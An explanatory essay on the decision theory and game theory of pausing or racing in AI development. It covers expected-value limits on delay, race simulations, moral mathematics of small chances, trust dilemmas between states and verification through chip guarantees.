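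Another objection is that the arithmetic treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certainty that 10% of people die. Jones makes the same assumption and says that many people would reject it, which could lead to lower limits. Bostrom's later models give less weight to years added to an already long life, because few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. This lengthens the best delay, but seldom by much.

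Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. On this view, the joint halt worth seeking is a short one near the end of development, perhaps with inspectors checking that the largest American and Chinese data centres are idle. Timing it would be difficult, because negotiators would need to prepare the agreement years before anyone wanted to use it, and governments would have to recognise when to begin the halt.

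### What winning is worth

Futures in which humanity survives may also differ in value depending on who builds the technology. One participant in the debate wrote a simulation expecting to show that an AI race between the United States and China would be a mistake, but found that racing scored higher. The simulation's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a future in which a multinational project builds the AI without time pressure.

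| Path | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The United States withdraws and China builds alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A multinational project builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These inputs are averages of wide distributions. Over many random draws, racing scored 0.754 and withdrawing scored 0.722. A US withdrawal combined with a campaign for the multinational project scored 0.748 if the campaign had a 10% chance of success and 0.774 if it had a 20% chance. The author concluded that the campaign was worthwhile at 20% or more, but these scores put the break-even chance at about 12%.

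The result depends on how often the United States wins. The author assumed China was one year behind but drew the two countries' completion dates independently, from distributions spanning many years, so the United States won only slightly more than half of the simulated races. The author partly acknowledged this weakness. If the United States were certain to win, racing would score 0.855 and the campaign would need a 51% chance of success.

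The 12% threshold depends even more on what happens after a refusal. In the simulation, the United States stands aside while China builds. A commenter replied that a country can propose a joint project and keep racing for as long as a major party refuses to join. A failed attempt then leads back to the race, which is worth 0.754, so any chance of reaching 0.98 makes the attempt worthwhile before subtracting any losses from trying. The 12% threshold therefore applies to stopping alone while asking others to stop, and is of little use for judging a conditional offer. The author answered that either side might join the project and secretly defect, and doubted that chip tracking would catch this, because new methods might need fewer chips or different ones.

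The gap between 0.95 and 0.80 also assumes that the winner gets to shape the world. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain) would gain one. That country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. It would still need factories to make the weapons, a rival could steal or copy the model, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the data centres. Very rapid progress could widen the lead, but would also make it more likely that no human government controlled the result.

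They express this by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a country that races alone gets 4, two that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and one that holds back while the other races gets 0. The dangers of a race reduce the payoff of mutual racing to 1, and doubts about the prize reduce the payoff of racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

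This is right only in the strict sense. If the rival holds back, a country now gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing still never does worse. The prize would have to fall a little below 3 to produce a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the numbers are meant to show only an order of preference, and they set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance. Including that possibility could push the payoff of mutual racing below 0, which would make holding back at least as good whatever the rival did.

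If winning is worth less, an actor also gives up less by losing. If a surviving world in the simulation were worth 0.9 no matter who built the AI, racing and standing aside would both score about 0.77, and there would be almost no case for racing.

### A halt that never ends

Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research did, but others become permanent. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it turned into a phase-out. In 2023, one opponent of an indefinite AI pause estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Nobody knows how to prove a new system safe, so officials might never find the evidence they needed to lift a ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, which would make the jump larger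 and more frightening when development resumed.

Bostrom compares the problem to that of a swimmer at the edge of cold water, who always prefers to go in a little later. Competition usually stops this kind of procrastination, but a global agreement would remove the competition. An agreement that was better at preventing cheating might also be harder to end.

Suppose one successful agreement in ten became permanent. Using Bostrom's lifespans, a permanent halt would leave people now alive with 40 years instead of 1,400, a loss of 97%, so the average d/V from this danger alone would be 9.7%. That exceeds the 8.2% limit for a default risk of 10% but is far below the 71% limit for a default risk of 75%. Someone who hopes for a vastly larger civilisation might count a permanent halt as a catastrophe. The residual risk would then be 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%, which is higher than the 10% risk on the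 default path.

Enforcement could do damage too. The opponent of an indefinite pause put the price of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, at about $1 million in 2023, and thought that much computation might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. As the price fell, inspectors would need to watch smaller and smaller operators, and stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what researchers publish. The opponent argued that this would lead to a world government with equally far-reaching surveillance.

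A commenter replied that states would abandon the pause before they accepted such a regime. That may well be true, but then the pause gives less protection. An estimate shouldn't count both the full harm of a police state and the full danger of a collapse against the agreement, since each mostly rules out the other. Power can also become concentrated without an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it among the catastrophes that a race makes more likely. Only the difference between the paths with and without an agreement belongs in d, and it could be negative.

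### Futures worse than extinction

If extinction has a value of 0, some futures in which humanity survives could have negative values. A permanent tyranny might torture its subjects, or an advanced civilisation might use vast numbers of suffering digital minds as tools. For a world in which China wins, the race simulation uses a distribution of values with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about one draw in twenty is worse than extinction.

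It is therefore wrong to aim only at raising the chance of survival. Suppose the default path has a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, a 1% chance of a tyranny worth −5, and an 89% chance of a good future worth 1. Its expected value is 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.84. An agreement cuts the chance of extinction to 2% but raises the chance of tyranny to 3%, which leaves 95% for the good future. Its expected value is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so the agreement would be a mistake even though it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 98%.

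The −5 is hard to defend or attack because there are no market prices or safety regulations from which to estimate it. Some people believe that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering, and no finite number can represent that view. An advocate of an agreement who doesn't share that view still has to ask whether the agreement's monitoring powers could outlast the emergency, and who would hold them.

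## The chance of success and the chance of making the difference

Weir's clerk was the only person in the valley seeking an agreement, so any agreement would have been the clerk's doing. Few real campaigners are in that position. People are already trying to slow the AI race, for instance, and they might succeed without a newcomer's help.

Let p0 be the chance that coordination happens if the agent does nothing, and let p, as before, be the chance if the agent tries. The agent's contribution is the increase, p − p0. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of an AI agreement from 10% to 10.1%, and an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, from 75% to 15%. Without the campaign, the risk is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 69%. With it, the risk is 0.101 × 0.15 + 0.899 × 0.75 = 68.94%. The campaign averts 0.06 percentage points of risk, or six chances in 10,000. The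 earlier formula, with p at 10.1% and a default risk of 75%, would have given a reduction of 6.06 points, which is 101 times the correct figure.

If failure does no harm, the campaign is worthwhile when (p − p0) times the 60-point reduction exceeds c/V. A campaign that costs 1% of V would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 1.7 points to break even. The earlier table for Plan A gave 1.7% as the break-even chance of success, whereas here 1.7 points is the break-even increase in that chance. A campaign that adds only 0.1 points must cost less than 0.06% of V. Even that limit is generous, because counting only Americans now alive, at Jones's $10 million each, 0.06 points of risk is worth $6,000 per person, or about $2 trillion in total. It is harder to know whether the campaign adds 0.1 points or nothing.

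### God's coin

Some people dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff appears to justify any sacrifice. Defenders often reply that the work can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk of catastrophe is high. In April 2026, one writer on AI risk argued that both sides were wrong, and used a story to show the flaw in the defence.

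God will flip a coin at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

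His answer gives you no reason to hand over the wallet, because his power over the coin is as doubtful as before. If the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion, paying him has a one in two trillion chance of saving everyone from hell, since the coin might have landed heads anyway. If hell had been certain otherwise, that chance would have been one in a trillion. Doubling the default risk doubles the chance that paying makes the difference, but that chance is still tiny. The decision depends on this chance, and the default risk is only one factor in it.

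The writer nevertheless thinks this probability is high enough for most people who worry about AI. The outcome is still undecided, and almost anyone is within about four degrees of separation of a president or the head of an AI company. This shows the chance is far better than one in a bajillion, but it may still be small. If each of four people in a chain has a 1% chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting through. Someone who knows a legislator's adviser has a shorter chain, and most people can start more than one chain.

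Estimates for people who work on the problem full time are much higher. A participant in a related discussion guessed that one person's career in AI safety reduces the risk by about 50 in a million or less, and thought that chance too small to devote a life to. Another replied that nobody would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize justified the ticket price. If 50 in a million is right, the career saves 400,000 of the eight billion people now alive, on average.

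Commenters on the coin story raised a more serious difficulty, which is that a person who tries to prevent an AI catastrophe might help to cause one, whereas the stranger can only fix the coin or do nothing. Most people in the field think that some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which ones. The writer accepted the point. An activist with three chances in a million of averting catastrophe and two of causing it reduces the risk by one in a million. If the chance of causing it is four in a million, the activist increases the risk and should not act. Similarly, the campaign above averts 0.06 points, but it would do more harm than good if it made the race more dangerous by 0.07 points whenever no agreement followed.

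Another commenter defended the usual answer, arguing that people who say the risk is high are often discussing what a government should do, and assuming that a government could reduce a large risk if it tried. The writer agreed that this assumption is safe for the United States government. But it is safer for domestic regulation than for a treaty, because even a powerful government can't sign for another country.

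### The value of a vote

Elections offer a way to work out the value of a small chance of changing a large outcome. If voting has no other benefits, the expected value of a vote is

P × B × N − C,

where P is the probability that the vote decides the election, B is the average net benefit to each citizen if the better candidate wins, N is the number of citizens and C is the cost of voting. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used a P of one in 100 million for a voter in a large marginal American state, and an N of 200 million. The expected value is then 2B − C. Voting is worthwhile if the better president would benefit the average American by more than half of what it costs to vote.

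Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated P for the 2008 presidential election, using state forecasts based on polls from the week before. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for an Electoral College win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied if the state were necessary. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

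If the better candidate was worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, an average vote was worth $500, and a vote in one of those four states was worth $3,000. Anyone who counted only their own $100 could expect less than a thousandth of a cent from voting. These values assume that the voter knows which candidate is better. A voter who is 60% sure, and would do as much harm by choosing wrongly as good by choosing rightly, contributes an average of 0.60 × $500 − 0.40 × $500 = $100. A voter who is only 50% sure contributes nothing on average, however close the race is.

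The chance of a tie depends on the forecast. If a state has a million voters and every result between 48% and 52% for one candidate is forecast to be equally likely, there are about 40,000 possible totals, so the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 40,000. If there is also a 1 in 250 chance that the state decides the election, P is about 1 in 10 million. But if a reliable forecast has the candidate between 51% and 55%, a tie is almost impossible, even with the same number of voters.

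Parfit lists ignoring small chances as one of his "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. People also should not ignore a small chance that comes up often. If 100 reactors each have 100 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a disaster, a disaster will happen about every 100 days.

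### Acts that matter only past a threshold

After most elections, every voter can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without them. People say similar things about signing petitions, giving up meat and driving less. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives a general reply based on expected value. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is an order for one more. The shopper doesn't need to know how big the crates are, because a bigger crate makes the order larger and less likely in the same proportion.

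Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who happens to be 25th in line. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, since 66 would have produced the same two orders. If exactly 50 buy, every one of them makes a difference. Kagan also allows an exception for a shopper who somehow learned that exactly 66 other people would buy, since a 67th purchase wouldn't affect any order.

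Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that real people often know enough to be much closer to that exception than to Kagan's ignorant shopper. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, for an expected effect of one shirt. Anyone who knows Richard's sales record can see that the expected effect is actually close to zero, because the unsold shirts are a buffer against small changes in demand. Budolfson thinks that meat supply chains and power grids contain similar buffers. The chance of making a difference usually depends much more on how far the group is from the tipping point than on how many people are in it.

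Suppose a government will open treaty talks if a million people sign a petition. If the organisers think that any total between 500,000 and 1.5 million is equally likely, each signature has a one-in-a-million chance of starting the talks. If such petitions always get between 300,000 and 400,000 signatures, one more has almost no chance of starting them. The same is true if two million people are certain to sign.

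Kagan and Budolfson could both accept these figures, since they mainly disagree about how much people know in typical cases. In diplomacy, nobody has a sales record showing how close a government is to changing its mind, which makes it harder to be sure that a buffer exists. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their AI treaty doesn't exist yet, so one more letter is probably much less likely to tip a government now than it would be if ministers were wavering. Dividing the value of a treaty by the number of campaigners would therefore exaggerate what a letter achieves today.

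In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses a related argument from Budolfson. If one car trip pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, someone else's trip would have done so a fraction of a second later. Some philosophers reply that in a chaotic atmosphere even that delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so these possibilities cancel out. There is still a remote chance that global emissions will peak exactly at a threshold, in which case every trip would have mattered.

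One person's effort also sometimes brings about a political agreement only slightly sooner, but here a short delay can do more harm. If an agreement would reduce the risk by two percentage points for every year it was in force, starting it a week earlier would avert about 0.04 points, two thirds of what the campaign at the start of this section achieves. An agent could therefore do a lot of good by hastening an agreement that was going to happen anyway.

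Nefsky's own objection is that expected utility gives the wrong moral verdicts whichever way the climate calculation comes out. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the expected harm of a drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong. If it is large enough to make her Sunday drive wrong, then one of Green's rare trips with the same emissions and pleasure is wrong too. Nefsky prefers what Kant called an imperfect duty, in this case a duty to refrain enough of the time but not on every occasion.

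This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use expected utility to explain what people owe each other. It is less of a problem for a government or foundation deciding whether to back a treaty, which mainly wants to know what its support would change. It isn't strange for two identical drives to have identical expected effects. Nefsky notes, however, that the underlying problem extends to activism, because it is hard to believe that one signature or one extra protester will change a government's decision.

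### Helping without making a difference

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) rejects Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act must have some chance of changing the outcome to help bring it about. Voters often feel that they are making progress towards electing their candidate without supposing that the result will depend on them, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

Nefsky's main example, adapted from Parfit, is set in a desert where 10,000 men are suffering from thirst. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will divide the water equally among the men. Each pint gives every man about one extra drop, too little for him to notice. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that saying people should contribute in order to do their part presupposes what it needs to show. If the pint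 is useless to the men, it is hard to see how pouring it in counts as doing one's part in relieving their thirst. If the point is only to express solidarity, holding up a banner would do just as well. She concludes that there must be a sense in which the pint helps.

Critics doubt that this sense of helping gives anyone a reason to act. *What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account has troubling implications in some cases, and that any reason people have to act in such situations must come from somewhere else. Her idea also doesn't fit directly into an expected-utility calculation, because an act with no chance of changing any outcome adds nothing to the sum.

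Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current too slightly for the victim to notice. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off and says he is when every switch is on, so at some point one more switch must change his answer and therefore make a difference he can perceive. By the same reasoning, if a minister would refuse to negotiate after receiving no letters but would agree after receiving 100,000, some additional letter must change the decision. This shows that a tipping point exists, but not that the next letter is likely to reach it, which was Budolfson's point.

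### When members and groups reach different answers

The campaign that adds 0.1 points to the chance of an agreement might consist of 1,000 volunteers, each giving up time worth $1,000. If their efforts simply add up, each volunteer averts 0.00006 percentage points of risk. A volunteer who counts only her own life, at $10 million, gets $6 worth of safety for her $1,000 of time, so she should not volunteer. But if all 1,000 take part, each gets $6,000 worth of safety for the same $1,000. The volunteers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which even selfish people should want the campaign to go ahead, though each would rather leave it to the others.

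A volunteer who counts every American's life equally contributes about $2 billion worth of safety. The campaign's benefit and cost are both 1,000 times hers, so for her, if the campaign is worthwhile, her share is too, even if its effect on the total risk is negligible.

Conflicts may be rarer than they look in threshold cases as well. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's effort useless usually count against the group's effort too. If supply chains contain buffers, it matters whether enough people are likely to change their behaviour to get past the buffer. If a petition needs a million signatures and has 350,000, a drive that can add 10,000 won't reach the target even if its organisers think of themselves as a group, because they would still need a plan for finding the other 640,000.

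A commenter on the story of God's coin argued that tiny chances stop looking like Pascal's mugging when many people's acts add up to a large change. This is right if the efforts do add up. If a million volunteers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all depend on the same unlikely fact, such as a hostile government being willing to consider an agreement, they may succeed or fail together, and the group's chance could still be one in a million.

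Groups can also go wrong by dividing credit equally among their members. In one of Parfit's examples, four people are needed on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Five are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. That person should save the ten, because the other four would save the miners anyway. But if all five went to the platform and divided the credit equally, each would be credited with 20 lives, which would make joining the others seem better than saving ten.

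In another version only four rescuers exist, and any one of them could leave to save 50 other people instead. Dividing the credit equally gives each rescuer 25 lives, which makes leaving to save the 50 look better. But if one leaves, all 100 miners die, so a rescuer who expects the other three to stay should stay too. Parfit accepts that each of the four then saves 100 lives with the help of the others, so the credits add up to 400 even though only 100 people are saved. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a smaller example, in which a debater wins the votes of two judges out of three, and the debater and those two judges are each responsible for the whole victory.

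This double-counting is harmless when one person is choosing and the others' choices are fixed, but it can mislead someone who directs them all. Suppose each of the four rescuers could save a different 50 people elsewhere. If the others are staying, each should still stay, because that saves 100 people rather than 50. But a coordinator should send all four away, because together they would save 200 people rather than 100. A foundation that funds four organisations, each essential to the same treaty, could make the same mistake by counting the treaty's full value as the benefit of each grant. It needs to compare that value once with the total cost of the four grants.

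The credit given to individuals can also add up to less than what they achieve together. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, none of them makes a difference, but together they save everyone. In Kagan's shop, the overcounts and undercounts cancel out on average when the number of buyers is uncertain. If any number from 50 to 74 is equally likely, the butcher orders 50 chickens in every case. With exactly 50 buyers, each is responsible for 25 chickens, for a total of 1,250. With any other number, nobody is responsible for any. The average total across the 25 cases is therefore 50 chickens, which is the number he orders.

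A rescuer who isn't sure that the other three will come has to estimate how likely they are to. If each of them is 90% likely to come, independently of the others, joining saves 0.9³ × 100 = 73 miners on average, more than the 50 the rescuer could save alone. If each is 70% likely to come, joining saves only 34 on average, and the rescuer should go elsewhere. The two choices save the same number on average when each of the other three is about 79% likely to come.

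## What each party must believe about the others

The rescuer on the platform had to estimate whether three other people would come. A government considering halting its AI programme has a similar problem, except that its rival is making the same estimate about it. Both may be willing to stop but may carry on because neither is sure the other will stop. How sure each must be depends on four payoffs.

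### The belief threshold

Let a be an agent's payoff if both sides cooperate, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if it exploits a cooperator, and d its payoff if both refuse. (This c is a payoff, not the cost of an attempt.) If the agent thinks the other side will cooperate with probability q, cooperating has an expected utility of qa + (1 − q)b, and refusing has qc + (1 − q)d. Cooperating is at least as good when

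q ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The agent loses d − b by cooperating with someone who refuses, and a − c by refusing someone who cooperates. In a trust dilemma both losses are positive, so the threshold lies between 0 and 1.

When the dam is safe only if both villages release their water, a is 4, b is 0, and c and d are both 3, so Weir should release if it is at least 75% sure that its neighbour will too. If the dam needed all four villages to release, and the other three decided independently, each of them would have to be at least 91% likely to release before Weir should. In the version where every release helps a little, a − c is −1, so Weir should not release even if it is certain that its neighbour will.

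Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races against it, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did. Their text describes the opposite, so they presumably swapped the two numbers by mistake. With the numbers switched back, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 1/9, or about 11%. The villages also face a trust dilemma, but Weir needs nearly seven times as much confidence.

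One way to compare the two equilibria is by what the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its move is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the belief threshold is below 50%. For the villages, releasing the water is better for everyone, but keeping it is risk-dominant. For the two states in the corrected table, restraint is both better for everyone and risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave priority to the equilibrium that everyone prefers, which makes sense if rational players can count on each other to recognize it. A village council that doubts this has good reason to keep its water.

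### How bad catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues derive the payoffs from assumptions about the race. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make development as safe as possible. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the competition, so one of the two still reaches superintelligence first. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that it keeps control. Roussel and colleagues set s at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, based on surveys of AI researchers.

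The expected utility of state i, whose rival is j, is

P(win) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(lose) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both race or both pause, the leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the gap is zero. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the safety level of a racing state. With σ at 0.1 and equally capable states, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

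The payoffs below are for two equal states when the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1, and the loss from catastrophe is four times the value of a safe win. They follow from the model's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.308 |
| State races | 0.204 | −0.175 |

Racing yields 0.296 less than pausing if the rival pauses, and pausing yields 0.133 less than racing if the rival races. Pausing therefore has the higher expected value when a party believes the chance that its rival will pause is above 0.133 / (0.296 + 0.133), or 31%.

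Two values of C mark where the game changes. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and the best reply to a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For the two equal states, these values are about 1.6 and 8.9, also derived from the model. When C is between them, the states face a trust dilemma, and the confidence they need falls steeply as C rises.

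| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What the states face | Chance of the rival pausing that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is high enough |
| 2 | Trust dilemma | 79% |
| 4 | Trust dilemma | 31% |
| 8 | Trust dilemma | 3% |
| 10 | Pausing is best regardless | 0% |

Pausing becomes risk-dominant when C exceeds about 2.9. A state needs strong evidence that its rival will pause if it thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, but hardly any if it thinks catastrophe is eight times as bad.

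Roussel and colleagues call the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leader then pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The laggard sees the leader slow down and races to overtake it. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice (a gap of 0.2), Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and there is no trust dilemma at any C. With a smaller lead and a 73% chance of winning, the trust dilemma arises only when C is between 2.8 and 4.3. Mutual trust is therefore mainly a problem for near equals, and a clear leader must worry more about whether the laggard has anything to lose.

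The limits also depend on the other assumptions. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the trust range for equal states runs from 0.8 to 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, it runs from 0.8 to 2.2, because luck then matters more and racing gives a smaller advantage.

The two sides may also disagree about C, a case that Roussel and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose Washington puts C at 4 and Beijing puts it at 2. Washington then needs to be at least 31% sure that Beijing will pause, but Beijing needs to be at least 79% sure that Washington will, so the less worried government needs more assurance. Now suppose Washington doesn't know Beijing's estimate of C, and sees a 40% chance that it is below 1.6 and Beijing will race regardless. Washington should then pause only if it thinks there is at least a 52% chance that Beijing would pause if its estimate were higher, since 0.60 × 0.52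 is about 31%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration that 28 countries made at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of growing worry, but the model depends on the ratio of the danger to the prize, and a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk while still thinking the prize is nearly as large as the danger.

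### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who favour racing think the parties are really in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust would help. RAND, a research organisation, has published two models that start from this view.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost, K.

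Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than K, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma. Putting the model's payoffs into the formula for the belief threshold gives

q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / K.

Suppose the first mover gets 10, the second gets 2, and x is 20%. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the shared loss is 2, each country accelerates whatever it believes about its rival. If the loss is 3, a country needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and if the loss is 12, only 20% sure. The paper's title therefore describes one of two cases, and the size of the shared loss determines which one applies.

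*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its model, the United States and China begin in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. However, adding the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

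Katzke and Futerman reply that advocates of racing can't treat the danger as small, because their own assumptions imply that it is large. Racing is worthwhile only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected this would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The advantage would also have to come from a very rapid jump in capability, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. And whoever commanded the system would have as great an advantage over domestic opponents as over foreign ones, so a democracy that won the race might lose its constitutional government.

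To put numbers on this argument, suppose a state values its security and political order at 1 and the loss of either at 0. Let g be the chance that a state racing alone gets past all three dangers. Assume that if both states race, each has a g/2 chance of keeping its security and political order, that a state holding back alone loses everything, and that mutual restraint is safe. The belief threshold is then g/(2 − g). If the state has an 80% chance of getting past each danger, g is 51% and the threshold is 34%. If g is 85%, the threshold is 74%. Any risk turns the race into a trust dilemma, but the threshold is high when the risk is small.

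The argument is weakest in assuming that mutual restraint is safe. If an agreement had a 30% chance of ending with the rival in command, perhaps through a secret project, mutual restraint would be worth 0.7. A state with an 85% chance of winning safely on its own would then prefer to race against a rival that held back, and the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

It also matters what the parties expect to happen after they stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, invites readers to put their own estimates of the danger into the payoffs. If nobody building is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −k, a state prefers not to race alone once the risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). For a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. At Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk, k would have to be at least 5.7. Their own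 limit is only 1.6, mainly because their pausing states still have an even chance of winning safely later. Negotiators can therefore reduce the temptation to cheat by giving both sides a credible share in what comes after the halt.

### Offering to stop if the other side stops

A state that stops first and hopes for the best needs to meet the belief threshold. A state that makes a conditional commitment doesn't, because it carries on if the rival refuses. The payoff b, for cooperating alone, drops out of its calculation, and it compares mutual restraint with mutual refusal. If the offer costs k, it is worth making when

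q ≥ k / (a − d),

where q is now the chance that the rival accepts and complies.

In Roussel and colleagues' model with C at 2, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and a mutual race 0.125. If making the offer sacrifices 1% of the value of a safe win, it is worth making when it has at least a 2.7% chance of success. Stopping first would need a 79% chance. With C at 4, the two thresholds are 1.5% and 31%. Much of the debate about whether one country can trust another is therefore about stopping first, which hardly any treaty proposal would require a government to do.

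The offer can work in a prisoner's dilemma too, as long as each side can see what the other does and match it immediately. The rival can then no longer race while the other state stops, so it must choose between both stopping and both racing, and it prefers that both stop. Real governments, however, take time to notice a breach and respond. Katzke and Futerman add that promises alone are weak when survival is at stake, because the credibility a leader loses by breaking a public pledge is trivial beside the loss of the country. They therefore rely on verification, which makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs.

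A model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) can show how much the speed of detection matters. The guarantees are a proposed security processor on each AI chip, which could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Mutual compliance is worth 1, winning an unrestrained race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of following a race, is also worth 0. If w is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × w, so compliance is better as long as w is below 74%.

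Aarne and Petrie expect w to stay close to 50% if detection is fast. Their model implies a belief threshold of zero when w is 50%, 42% when it is 60%, and 83% when it is 70%, assuming that two sides that race from the start have equal chances. Finding a violation a few months earlier could therefore help an agreement as much as years of better relations.

These results depend heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one content with what it had would put it near 1. At a value of 2, w has to stay below 56%. At 3, cheating is worthwhile even if the other side detects it at once, unless the risk of catastrophe is above a third.

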